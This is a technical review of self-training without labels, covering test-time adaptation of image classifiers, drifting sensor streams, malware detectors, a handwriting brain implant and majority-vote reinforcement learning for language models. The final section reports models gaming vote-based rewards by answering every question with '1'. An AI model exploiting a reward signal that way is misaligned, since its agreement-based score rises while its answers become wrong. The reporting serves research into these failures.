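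| Method | Older stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and ETA appeared stable on the older stream but collapsed on CCC. Of the earlier methods that update weights, only EATA outperformed the unadapted network at every difficulty level. RDumb clearly outperforms EATA at the medium level, but at the easy and hard levels its lead is about as large as the variation between runs.

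EATA's success also depended on the network. With a vision transformer, which has no batch normalisation, EATA scored 38.5% at the medium level, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. On the older stream, EATA had beaten the same unadapted transformer by 44.4% to 40.1%. RDumb also scored below the unadapted model at the hard level with Swin, another transformer design (8.0% against 9.3%).

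Small datasets can hide collapse. Press and colleagues ran Tent on the ten-class CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images and saw no collapse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned after 160 batches of other damage in a 256-batch CIFAR-10-C stream. Yet Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, measured 20.1% accuracy for Tent over 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, against 56.5% for the unadapted model. Differences in learning rate or network may explain the disagreement, and a developer without labels would find it hard to judge either one.

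### Filtering uncertain inputs

The simplest safeguard is to update only on confident predictions. EATA skips an image when the entropy of its prediction exceeds 2.76 (the maximum with 1,000 classes is 6.91). It also skips an image whose class probabilities closely resemble the running average of past predictions, so that a common class does not supply most of the updates. Each remaining image gets a weight of exp(2.76 − H), where H is the entropy of its prediction, so a prediction with an entropy of 0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with an entropy of 2.5.

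Filtering makes adaptation faster and more accurate at first, as ETA's score on the older stream suggests. On CCC it only postponed collapse, since ETA, which has the same filters as EATA, fell to 1.1% at the medium level. The filters rely on the model's own confidence, which self-training inflates. EATA is also sensitive to the filter threshold. When Press and colleagues raised it from 2.76 to 4.84, EATA fell almost to chance at every level of CCC, while RDumb did not. *The Entropy Enigma* found that images the model misclassifies are nearly as useful for adaptation as the full set, which raises doubt about what confidence filters select for.

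SAR, from 2023, combines filtering with a search for stable weights, which it aims to make less vulnerable to a few noisy updates. For each batch, it finds the small change to the weights, of length at most r, that would raise entropy most. It then updates the weights so that entropy stays low even after that change. Sójka and colleagues measured 22.3% accuracy for SAR on a medium CCC run, compared with 16.8% without adaptation and 27.3% from recomputing batch statistics alone.

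### Staying near the source model

EATA's other safeguard is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their source values. The penalty is stronger for more important weights. On CCC at the medium level, EATA scored 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it. The penalty also slows useful adaptation, and on the older stream EATA scored two points below ETA, which lacks the penalty.

The penalty is hard to set. Press and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 100 worked best on a separate set of damaged images, but on hard CCC it gave 3.8% accuracy, against 8.7% for the default of 2,000. With the vision transformer, accuracy fell from 38.5% at 2,000 to 27.8% at 3,000 and 16.5% at 4,000. Estimating which model weights are important also requires data. The official version of EATA uses 2,000 clean ImageNet images for this, but a deployed system may not have them, so Press and colleagues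 used the first 2,000 images of the stream.

PeTTA adjusts the strength of its safeguards according to how far the model has drifted. It keeps a running average of the features of each predicted class and compares it with that class's average in the source data to get a number γ between 0 (no drift) and 1 (severe drift). It multiplies the penalty on weight changes by γ, and multiplies the speed at which its averaged teacher follows the student by 1 − γ. With the settings for ImageNet-C, a γ of 0.2 gives a penalty of 2 and a teacher rate of 0.0008, and a γ of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 and a teacher rate of 0.0001. PeTTA also trains the student to match the source model's full set of probabilities on each image.

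In the 20-visit test on ImageNet-C, PeTTA averaged 39.5% accuracy. Without its penalty on weight changes and its term for matching the source model's predictions, it averaged 6.6%. Adding only a fixed weight penalty raised this to 7.1%, while adding only the prediction matching raised it to 31.9%. Keeping the outputs close to the source model's seems to matter more than keeping the weights close.

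PeTTA needs a memory of recent images and some images from the source distribution, and it adapts a little more slowly at first. Its accuracy on CCC is also disputed. Hoang and colleagues reported about 36%, against 17% for the unadapted model, but Sójka and colleagues got 13.4%, which counts as collapse, when they ran the original code in their own test framework. Neither study establishes the cause of the difference.

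### Averaged teachers and frozen ones

An averaged teacher, as in Mean Teacher, changes more slowly than its student and so produces steadier labels. CoTTA applied this idea to continual adaptation in 2022. Its student learns to match the teacher's predictions. When the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies of that image. Sójka and colleagues write that the 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues treats averaged teachers as a protection against collapse, and they set out to test whether they are.

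After n updates, the teacher's weights are a weighted average of the source weights, whose share is βⁿ, and all the student's past weights. With the usual β of 0.999, the source share is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, which trained on the teacher's mistakes, so errors pass back and forth between the two.

To isolate the effect, Sójka and colleagues used only CoTTA's matching loss. With an averaged teacher, accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through ImageNet-C, 7.9% over 20 passes and 1.6% on CCC. With a teacher frozen at the source weights (β = 1), the corresponding figures were 28.8%, 31.3% and 27.2%. A slower average (β = 0.9999) beat the frozen teacher over 20 passes but fell well below it when CoTTA ran for 100 passes.

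A frozen teacher can still improve its student because the two see different versions of each image, as in FixMatch. The student learns to give the teacher's answer when shown a heavily altered copy, and in most of the tests it became more accurate than the teacher. The teacher's labels contain errors, but the errors do not grow. The share of images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong stayed flat with frozen teachers and usually rose with averaged teachers.

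Freezing the teacher limits how much the student can learn. On 20 passes through ImageNet-C, CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy, the best of any method tested, but only 35.4% with its teacher frozen. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, freezing reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 82.2% to 68.6%. Much of the gain from frozen teachers comes from recomputing batch statistics. When Sójka and colleagues switched off weight updates in frozen-teacher CoTTA, its average accuracy over four long streams rose from 49.8% to 51.1%, but the updates helped the other three methods they tested.

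### Full and partial resets

A reset removes all accumulated errors, along with everything useful the model has learned since the last reset. RDumb works because relearning is quick. On the damaged images that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its peak accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A model reset every 1,000 updates therefore spends most of its time near the peak. Accuracy on the tuning images was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so resetting somewhat late lowers accuracy only slightly.

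Sójka and colleagues criticise RDumb because its accuracy drops sharply after each reset, which is a problem for a system that people rely on continuously, and because the best interval between resets probably differs from one stream to another. RDumb does better in their own measurements than these criticisms suggest. The table covers five long streams: 20 passes each through CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and a set of drawings, paintings and clip art, plus one medium CCC run. AdaContrast, another method with an averaged teacher, also trains the network to give altered copies of one image similar features.

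| Method | CCC, batches of 64 | Average of five streams, batches of 64 | Average of five streams, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 16.8% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Batch statistics only | 27.3% | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| Tent | 1.2% | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| SAR | 22.3% | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| EATA | 36.3% | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| PeTTA | 13.4% | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| CoTTA | 8.3% | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 26.3% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
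| AdaContrast | 2.4% | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 23.6% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| RDumb | 37.0% | 53.3% | 46.2% |

RDumb has the best average with batches of 64, and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher has the best average with batches of 10. Recomputing batch statistics, which cannot accumulate errors, beats the ordinary averaged-teacher methods and comes within a few points of several more complex ones.

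*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives stronger evidence against fixed intervals. It compares intervals for a different adaptation method on streams at three levels of difficulty. An interval of 1,000, which suited RDumb, gave an average accuracy of 7.7%, while 20,000 gave 35.9%. Resetting when the model showed signs of being close to collapse raised the average to 38.3%. This method also resets only part of the network. Resetting a fixed half of the layers gave 37.9%, compared with 35.4% for a fifth and 37.3% for four fifths.

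Hoang and colleagues may have tested a weaker RDumb than the original. They describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images. With batches of 64, that is about 16 updates, far too few for ETA to reach its peak. They measured about 25% accuracy for it on CCC, while the other two studies found 37% or more at the medium level.

A badly designed reset can also fail. SAR restores an earlier copy of the model when a running average of its prediction entropy drops below 0.2. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9% on one kind of distortion without ever triggering this rule. On a continuous stream, the rule triggered about 9,000 times per run, but each time it restored a copy saved at the start of the current distortion, and that copy had already degraded. With a better detector, SAR reset only three times per run and exceeded 35.9% accuracy, while RDumb reset eleven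 times and reached 28.6%. RDumb also uses a different loss, so the reset schedule may not explain the whole gap.

CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every update. Sójka and colleagues found that the best proportion varied from stream to stream. Turning the resets off slightly raised the average over four long streams, from 51.2% to 52.4%.

### Balancing the classes

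The remaining safeguard directly counters the loss of variety in the model's predictions. Amar and Lindenbaum's method, SCALAR, stores the model's latest 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that every class receives the same total probability across them. The model then trains partly on these rescaled soft labels.

Suppose a window contains four messages with spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. They add up to 3.0 for spam and 1.0 for wanted mail, whereas equal shares would be 2.0 each. SCALAR multiplies the spam column by 2/3 and the wanted column by 2, then rescales each message so its two probabilities add up to one. The spam probabilities become 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33, which add up to 2.09, and further rounds bring the total closer to 2.0. The two messages the filter was least sure about are now labelled "wanted", which counteracts a drift towards calling everything spam.

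Amar and Lindenbaum tested EATA on damaged ImageNet images in which the set of common classes kept changing, with some classes up to 250 times as frequent as others. They counted a run as collapsed if accuracy on clean images was below 5% by the end of the stream, a much stricter test than falling below the unadapted model. At a learning rate 60 times higher than one that kept EATA stable, it collapsed in four of eight runs and averaged 23.0% accuracy. With SCALAR added, no run collapsed and the average was 43.0%. The researchers had switched off EATA's penalty on weight changes, so the version that collapsed was in effect ETA.

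At the lower learning rate, EATA scored 49.2% alone and 50.4% with SCALAR, and neither version collapsed in three runs. Both scores are higher than the 43.0% that SCALAR reached at the fast rate, so lowering the learning rate improved accuracy more than class balancing did. Similarly, SCALAR raised Tent's accuracy from 4.1% to 30.2% at 600 times the usual learning rate, but only from 32.5% to 33.5% at the usual rate.

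Equal shares are the wrong target when some classes are more common than others. In one test, only 50 of the 1,000 classes ever appeared. A cautious EATA specialised in them, and its accuracy rose from 48.8% on the first of five passes to 55.8% on the last. With SCALAR pushing predictions towards the 950 absent classes, it reached only 51.3%. Giving SCALAR the true class shares raised last-pass accuracy to 57.4%, but those shares are rarely known in deployment because working them out normally requires labels.

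## How has self-training fared on real data that drift for months or years?

The image streams on which adapting models collapsed were artificial, because researchers added the blur and noise and chose how quickly they changed. Self-training has also been tried on data with real drift. Tests on sensor and weather streams have been mostly inconclusive, malware detectors have done badly and then somewhat better, and a brain implant kept working for more than a year.

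### Following clusters when the labels stop

Researchers who study data streams call the delay between a prediction and the arrival of its true label "verification latency". In extreme verification latency, no labels arrive after the first batch. *Data Stream Classification Guided by Clustering on Nonstationary Environments* gives sensors and robots as typical cases, since new labels for them are expensive.

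Dyer, Capo and Polikar (2014), in *COMPOSE*, proposed a method for this setting that works as follows.

1. Train a semi-supervised classifier on the labelled examples and the newest unlabelled batch, and let it label the batch.
2. Draw a tight boundary around the examples of each class.
3. Shrink each boundary until only the examples near the middle of the class remain inside.
4. Use those central examples as the labelled data for the next batch, and go back to step 1.

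The method keeps the middle of each class because that part is most likely to overlap with the class's new position, whichever way the class moves. A later version, FAST COMPOSE, skips steps 2 and 3 and keeps every example. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) found no significant difference in accuracy between the versions, so selecting examples seems to matter little for accuracy.

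SCARGC, the method in the paper on clustering, is simpler. It sorts the first, labelled batch into a fixed number of clusters and gives each cluster a class. When enough new examples have arrived, it clusters them too and gives each new cluster the class of the nearest old cluster centre. It then retrains the classifier on these labels.

Both methods need each class to stay closer to its own previous position than to any other class's previous position. Suppose each message has two scores. Spam forms a cluster at (0, 0) that moves right, and wanted mail forms one at (8, 3) that moves left. If each cluster moves 1 unit between batches, both keep the correct labels as they pass each other, because the new spam cluster is always 1 unit from the old one and more than 3 from the old wanted-mail cluster. If batches arrive a sixth as often, each cluster moves 6 units at a time. Spam is then at (6,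 0), which is 6 units from its old position but only 3.6 from the old position of wanted mail. The two clusters swap labels, and the error carries over to every later batch.

Frequent batches do not help if the clusters meet at the same point. As in gradual self-training, unlabelled data cannot show whether the clusters crossed or turned back, and the nearest-centre rule always labels them as if they had turned back. A method that predicts each cluster's next position from its past movement could in principle label them correctly. TRACE is one such method, but Umer and Polikar left it out of their tests because it had shown no significant improvement over earlier ones.

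Besides crossing, SCARGC is vulnerable to a wrong choice of the number of clusters. Umer and Polikar compared four families of method on 14 artificial streams and one real stream of keystroke data. On the keystrokes, accuracy ranged from 84% to 91%. SCARGC scored 88.1% when told to look for ten clusters, but 57.4% with nine and 58.1% with eleven. A user without labels may have no way to find the right number.

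The other tests on real data give little evidence about whether following clusters helps. In one, classifiers had to tell a busy junction from an empty one in 5,412 traffic-camera images, taken over two weeks of changing light, fog and snow. All four methods Umer and Polikar tested were right about 76% of the time, compared with 58.5% for always giving the more common answer, but they did not test an unadapted classifier. Most of the methods did worse when they split the images into 20 batches, because the share of busy junctions then varied more from batch to batch.

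The longest test used 50 years of daily weather readings from an air base in Nebraska to tell whether it had rained. Dyer and colleagues labelled only 18 days of the first year and reported that COMPOSE was competitive with a group of classifiers that received true labels throughout. When Umer and Polikar ran FAST COMPOSE and three other methods on the same readings, every method ended up classifying every day as dry. This gave an accuracy of 69%, the share of dry days, and Umer and Polikar called the result inconclusive. Dyer and colleagues had compared COMPOSE only with other learners, not with a rule that always gives the same answer.

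Dyer and colleagues also acknowledge that COMPOSE cannot follow pure concept shift, such as two classes swapping labels while the data stay the same. A few new labels are enough to correct this. In one artificial test, a third class appeared at step 40 with 5% of its examples labelled, and COMPOSE tracked it from then on. Later methods have the same limit. In *AiGAS-dEVL*, Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues (2024) trace the outline of each cluster in more detail, which helps with irregular shapes, but they too say that a model without new labels can follow only slow drift.

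### Why malware changes on purpose

A malware detector classifies programs as harmful or harmless, usually from features of the file such as the permissions it requests. These inputs drift partly because phone and computer software gains new functions, and partly because malware writers try to evade detection. They disguise their code, compress or encrypt it, and switch to new methods of attack. Developers of harmless programs have no reason to evade detection, so the two classes drift at different speeds. *ADAPT* reports that, on two Android datasets, detectors were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps.

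True labels for suspicious programs arrive late because analysts usually have to run the programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they can do no damage, and the queue is long. A detector that could update itself in the meantime would be valuable. DroidEvolver, an early attempt for Android, combined five simple linear models in a weighted vote and updated them on the labels from that vote.

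According to *ADAPT*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, 2021) found that DroidEvolver did far worse once they removed biases from its test data, such as an unrealistic proportion of malware. Its accuracy dropped suddenly as it trained on its own wrong labels, a form of confirmation bias they called self-poisoning.

The proportion of malware matters because a detector's "malware" labels are wrong more often when malware is rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 500 of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 400 correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 6% of its malware labels are wrong. If only 100 are malware, it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, so 36% are wrong.

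Kan and colleagues built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but it still deteriorated quickly when it had only its own labels. *MORPH* (2024), a study of a rival method, compared its linear models with and without updates. The models were already failing as the data drifted, and updating them lowered their F1 score by a further 2.65%. (The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged programs that are malware and R is the share of malware that the detector flags.) *MORPH* also reports that adding some human labels reduces the self-poisoning.

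### ADAPT

ADAPT retrains a detector once a month.

1. Let the current detector classify the month's programs.
2. Keep the confident predictions, with one threshold for malware and another for harmless programs.
3. Make altered copies by replacing some of a program's features with those of other programs in the same class. Keep a copy only if the detector still gives it the same label.
4. Apply mixup, which makes the detector less overconfident.
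5. Retrain on all of this together with the original human-labelled data.

Each threshold τ moves with the detector's average confidence μ in that class during the month:

new τ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

With λ = 0.3, an old threshold of 0.70 and an average confidence of 0.80, the new threshold is 0.73. On one Android dataset, the best starting thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless programs and only 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. The malware threshold is deliberately lower because malware labelled harmless would train the detector to miss similar programs, and because the programs it rates as only fairly likely to be malware are the ones that show how malware has changed. However, the lower threshold also lets more harmless programs into the training set labelled as malware. This error grew over time, especially after four years.

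The table gives average monthly F1 scores. Every column except DroidEvolver++ uses XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. The last column shows retraining on the true labels without steps 3 and 4.

| Dataset | Test period | No updates | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 18 months | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 5½ years | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
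| BODMAS (Windows) | 6 months | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 11 months | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 6 weeks | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT helped most on the Android data, where drift had done the most harm. On APIGraph it cut the share of malware the detector missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, although false alarms rose from about 10 to 23 per 1,000 harmless apps. On Drebin both kinds of error fell, but the adapted detector still missed 56.6% of malware. The gains on the other three datasets were small because the unadapted detector was already good. With another kind of model, a random forest, ADAPT made no real difference on the Windows data and slightly lowered the score on BODMAS.

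The researchers used true labels to choose the settings. On Drebin and APIGraph, they trained on one year of labelled data, then tried 200 combinations of settings on labelled data from the next six months. On EMBER, they reused the settings from BODMAS and ADAPT still helped, which suggests that it does not need perfect tuning. They also measured how far each month's Android apps were from the training data. The distance grew steadily over the first test year, which they took as a sign that the drift was gradual enough for self-training.

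They also let people label 50 programs a month, which is about 4% of the monthly total on Drebin and under 2% on APIGraph.

| Updates | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, no human labels | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| 50 random programs labelled each month | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| The 50 least certain programs labelled each month | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| The 50 least certain, plus ADAPT | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Human labels on fifty randomly chosen programs gave better results than all of ADAPT's pseudo-labels, and fifty well-chosen ones did much better. Adding ADAPT to those human labels improved the results by less than a point. The well-chosen labels even gave better results than the true-label column of the earlier table, but the two experiments are not strictly comparable because the researchers tuned them separately and the human labels accumulated from month to month.

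*LFreeDA* (2025), a method for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because of the risk of self-poisoning. Its labelling model is trained on both the old labelled programs and the new unlabelled ones, whereas ADAPT uses the new programs only after labelling them.

### A brain implant that recalibrates itself

People who have lost speech or movement can write with an implant that records activity in the part of the brain that controls the hand. The user tries to write letters by hand, and a neural network called a decoder turns the signals into text. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* that these signals drift because the electrodes move slightly and wear out, individual neurons change, and the user's attempts at the same movement vary. A neuron's resting activity can change within minutes, and the movements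 it responds to can change over days. In earlier work with the participant in this study, a decoder less than a week old got 1.5% of characters wrong, but accuracy dropped significantly after more than two weeks. The usual remedy is for the user to stop and copy out known sentences, often every day, so that the decoder can be retrained.

Fan and colleagues replaced these sessions with self-training, in a method called CORP. After each sentence, it proceeds as follows.

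1. The decoder gives a probability for every character at each moment.
2. A small language model combines these with how often words follow one another in English, and produces several candidate sentences.
3. A larger language model, GPT-2 XL, ranks the candidates, and the best one appears on the screen.
4. The decoder trains on that sentence as a pseudo-label. Each update mixes in recordings from earlier days and adds random noise to the signals.
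5. Training stops once the loss falls below a set level, before the decoder starts to fit the mistakes that remain.

Suppose the user writes "the dog barked" and the decoder outputs "the dog barkef". The language models correct the last letter, and training then teaches the decoder to read the signal for that letter as a d. Without the correction, training would have reinforced the error.

The trial had one participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and two arrays of 96 electrodes. He used the system about once a month for 403 days, in 15 sessions, and copied sentences from a screen so that the researchers could count the errors. On average, the decoder got 6.2% of words wrong with CORP and 26.5% without updates. CORP also worked after long breaks between sessions. It did not fully restore the original performance. Before language-model correction, the decoder got 3.2% of characters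 wrong on the first day and 6.35% on average afterwards.

Fan and colleagues then replayed recordings from days 28 to 228 to compare methods on the same sentences.

| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No updates | 23.2% |
| Aligning new signals with those of the first day, without labels | 23.0% |
| CORP | 3.7% |
| CORP with the true sentences as labels | 2.1% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that handwriting signals are too complex for the alignment method, which had worked for moving a cursor. In a separate test of what each part of CORP contributes, the full method had a character error rate of 4.8%. The rate was 5.9% without noise, 6.4% without earlier recordings, and 19.2% when the decoder trained on its own raw output, with no language model to correct it.

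Fan and colleagues added random errors to the true sentences and trained the decoder on the result. The decoder's errors rose almost in proportion to the errors in the labels, but much more slowly when a language model corrected the sentences first. All the trial sentences came from a collection of published English, and the language models would have more trouble correcting the text of someone who writes mostly names or private abbreviations. The trial also had only one participant, so it does not show how well the method would work for others.

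Researchers have since turned to implants that decode attempted speech. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of long-term brain recordings, cites a speech decoder by Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues that uses lightweight test-time adaptation. It also cites work on decoders that do not depend on the order of the recorded neurons, a property that would make them less sensitive to some kinds of drift.

### Why the implant recovered more than the detectors

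The benefit ratio that Zhu and colleagues used for groups of people, which divides the gain from self-training by the gain from true labels, allows a rough comparison. In the replayed recordings, CORP got 92% of the reduction in errors that true labels would give. On the two Android datasets, ADAPT got between 28% and 82% of the gain in F1 from true labels, depending on the dataset and the kind of model. The measures differ, and Fan and colleagues had tuned CORP further for the replay, but the gap is large.

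The difference comes from how far the data move between updates, not from how fast they drift in calendar time, since neural signals change faster than malware does. CORP updates after every sentence, and about ten sentences are enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. ADAPT updates monthly, and a new kind of attack can appear in that time with no intermediate versions to link it to older ones. This may matter less than it seems. A version of ADAPT that sorts Windows malware into families classified between 6.6% and 9.8% of programs from new families as harmless, which is close to the 8.7% of all malware that the ordinary version missed.

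A bigger difference between the two systems is how the right answer for a given input changes. A pattern of brain activity that meant one letter in January can mean another in June, and a combination of features that used to mark harmless apps can come to mark malware whose authors copied it. As with any concept shift, a system cannot detect such a change from its inputs alone. But the implant's drift seems to have a fairly simple form. When Fan and colleagues froze most of the decoder and retrained only a first layer that adjusts the incoming signals, the character error rate rose by only 2.2 points, which suggests that much of the drift is a rotation of the whole set of signals. Malware authors have no reason to change their programs in such an orderly way.

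The language models could correct the implant's labels because their knowledge of English does not depend on the electrodes. They act like the second classifier in co-training, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. ADAPT has the original human-labelled programs, but these get older every month, and its thresholds rely on the detector's own confidence. Malware authors also control part of the unlabelled data, and the researchers leave the defence against deliberately planted programs to later work. A program's behaviour in a sandbox provides a second view of it. The ADAPT researchers used only features of the file itself and suggest adding this behaviour, though each program would then have to wait to be run in the sandbox.

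## What happens when language models train on labels made by models?

In the brain implant, a language model corrected another network's labels. Language models can also train on their own labels, but a solution to a maths problem is a page of working rather than a choice from a fixed list of classes. The model therefore needs a way to get one label from many different solutions, usually a vote.

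### Majority-vote self-training

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, at random, according to the probabilities it computes. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries, and majority-vote self-training uses this variation.

1. Take a question without a known answer and have the model write, say, 32 solutions.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution.
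3. Use the commonest answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if not.
5. Change the weights so that rewarded solutions become more likely and the others less likely.
6. Repeat with other questions, using the updated model.

Step 5 is reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of worked examples. In its simplest form, each solution's update to the weights is scaled by its reward minus the average reward of the 32 solutions. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) named the method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained the model on the same unlabelled questions they tested it on.

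A vote among many of a model's answers to the same question is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over a dozen wrong numbers. A single answer is usually wrong, but the most common answer is almost always right. Training on the most common answer makes the model more likely to give it on a single try.

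The vote can also be wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of 32 solutions, 14 give 15, 10 give 12 and 8 give other numbers. The pseudo-label is then 15, and the average reward is 14/32, or 0.44. Each solution that gives 15 gets a push of +0.56, and each of the others, including the 10 correct ones, gets −0.44.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the furthest that one update can go. If the winning answer has probability p, its new probability is at most

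kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the previous model. With k = 2, the wrong answer rises from 44% to 61% and the right one falls from 31% to 22%. The next vote is therefore more lopsided. After five such updates the wrong answer has 96% and the right one 2%, which is less than one solution in 32. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. He and colleagues proved that if the first winner keeps winning and each update raises its probability, that probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

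Taking a majority vote over more solutions does not help when the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. If a model gives the right answer with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m solutions picks the model's less likely answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). For ρ = 0.75, the vote is wrong at most 1.8% of the time with 32 solutions and 0.03% with 64. For ρ = 0.25, it is wrong at least 98.2% of the time with 32 solutions and 99.97% with 64.

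When two answers start nearly tied, luck in the first few votes decides the winner. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability of each outcome. In one of their simulations, the answer that started slightly behind won 30% of the runs. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions.

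### Matching true answers, then collapsing

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared vote rewards with rewards based on the true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, separately on three sets of problems. Each update used 32 solutions to each of 16 questions. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three recent American school competitions.

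On two of the sets, 12,000 problems from a collection called MATH and 919 older competition problems, training on the vote worked as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, the vote's best result was about 75% of what training on true answers achieved. On all three sets, the model's accuracy peaked at about double its original level.

With DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while training on true answers kept bringing slow gains. The match on MATH also depended on stopping in time, because accuracy collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the problems.

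The vote reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model answered every question with 1, surrounded by a few unrelated words. For example, when asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote the word "espionage" and answered 1 instead of 8.

### Why a single answer earns the full reward

The reward depends only on whether the 32 answers to a question agree. A model that solves every problem every time earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that gives the answer 1 to every question. Always giving the same answer is much easier to learn, and it also earns full reward on questions the model has never seen.

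Training also can't leave the collapsed state. When all 32 answers agree, every solution's reward equals the average, so every push is zero. Some versions of the algorithm divide each push by the standard deviation of the 32 rewards, which gives the last dissenting answers the heaviest penalties. A solution that disagrees with 14 matching ones gets a push of −0.88, but one that disagrees with 31 gets −5.57, even if it is the only correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) proves that this penalty grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. The image classifiers that ended up using only a few classes had a similar fault, since their loss also rewarded certainty whether or not the predictions were correct.

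Small sets of questions seem to be safer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller Alibaba model, on subsets of DAPO for 600 updates each. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on a competition with 30 problems. They suggest that votes on a small set soon become unanimous, after which the model stops changing, whereas with a steady supply of new questions the model keeps being rewarded for any habit that makes its answers agree. When He and colleagues trained on 32 questions where almost all the votes were wrong, accuracy on other problems still rose.

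### How widespread the failures are

He and colleagues tested five kinds of reward that need no true answers, including the vote and several measures of the model's own confidence. They tuned each one, and under almost every setting accuracy rose and then fell. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 updates. Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that confidence rewards also bring early gains in programming, but then risk reinforcing wrong programs.

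They also tracked reward accuracy, which compares each solution's reward with the one the true answer would have given. Under majority voting, reward accuracy fell while agreement rose. It was close to zero by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40. In practice, reward accuracy near zero means that nearly all the solutions agree on a wrong answer. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

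Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, and found that results depended heavily on the starting model. With vote rewards, only Qwen's maths-specialised model made lasting gains, in maths and science. The general Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, and the other models failed outright.

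Rahman and colleagues traced the failures to the reasoning of the weaker models, whose written steps often did not support their final answers. Llama could quickly earn full rewards by memorising answers. The researchers trained a three-billion-weight Llama model on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning and checked answers. Vote training then improved the model, which had already learned from a large amount of outside information.

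Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three models did on each problem during training. Across two maths tests, the models got worse at 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve another 0.7%. Most of the gains came from solving problems more consistently that the models could already solve.

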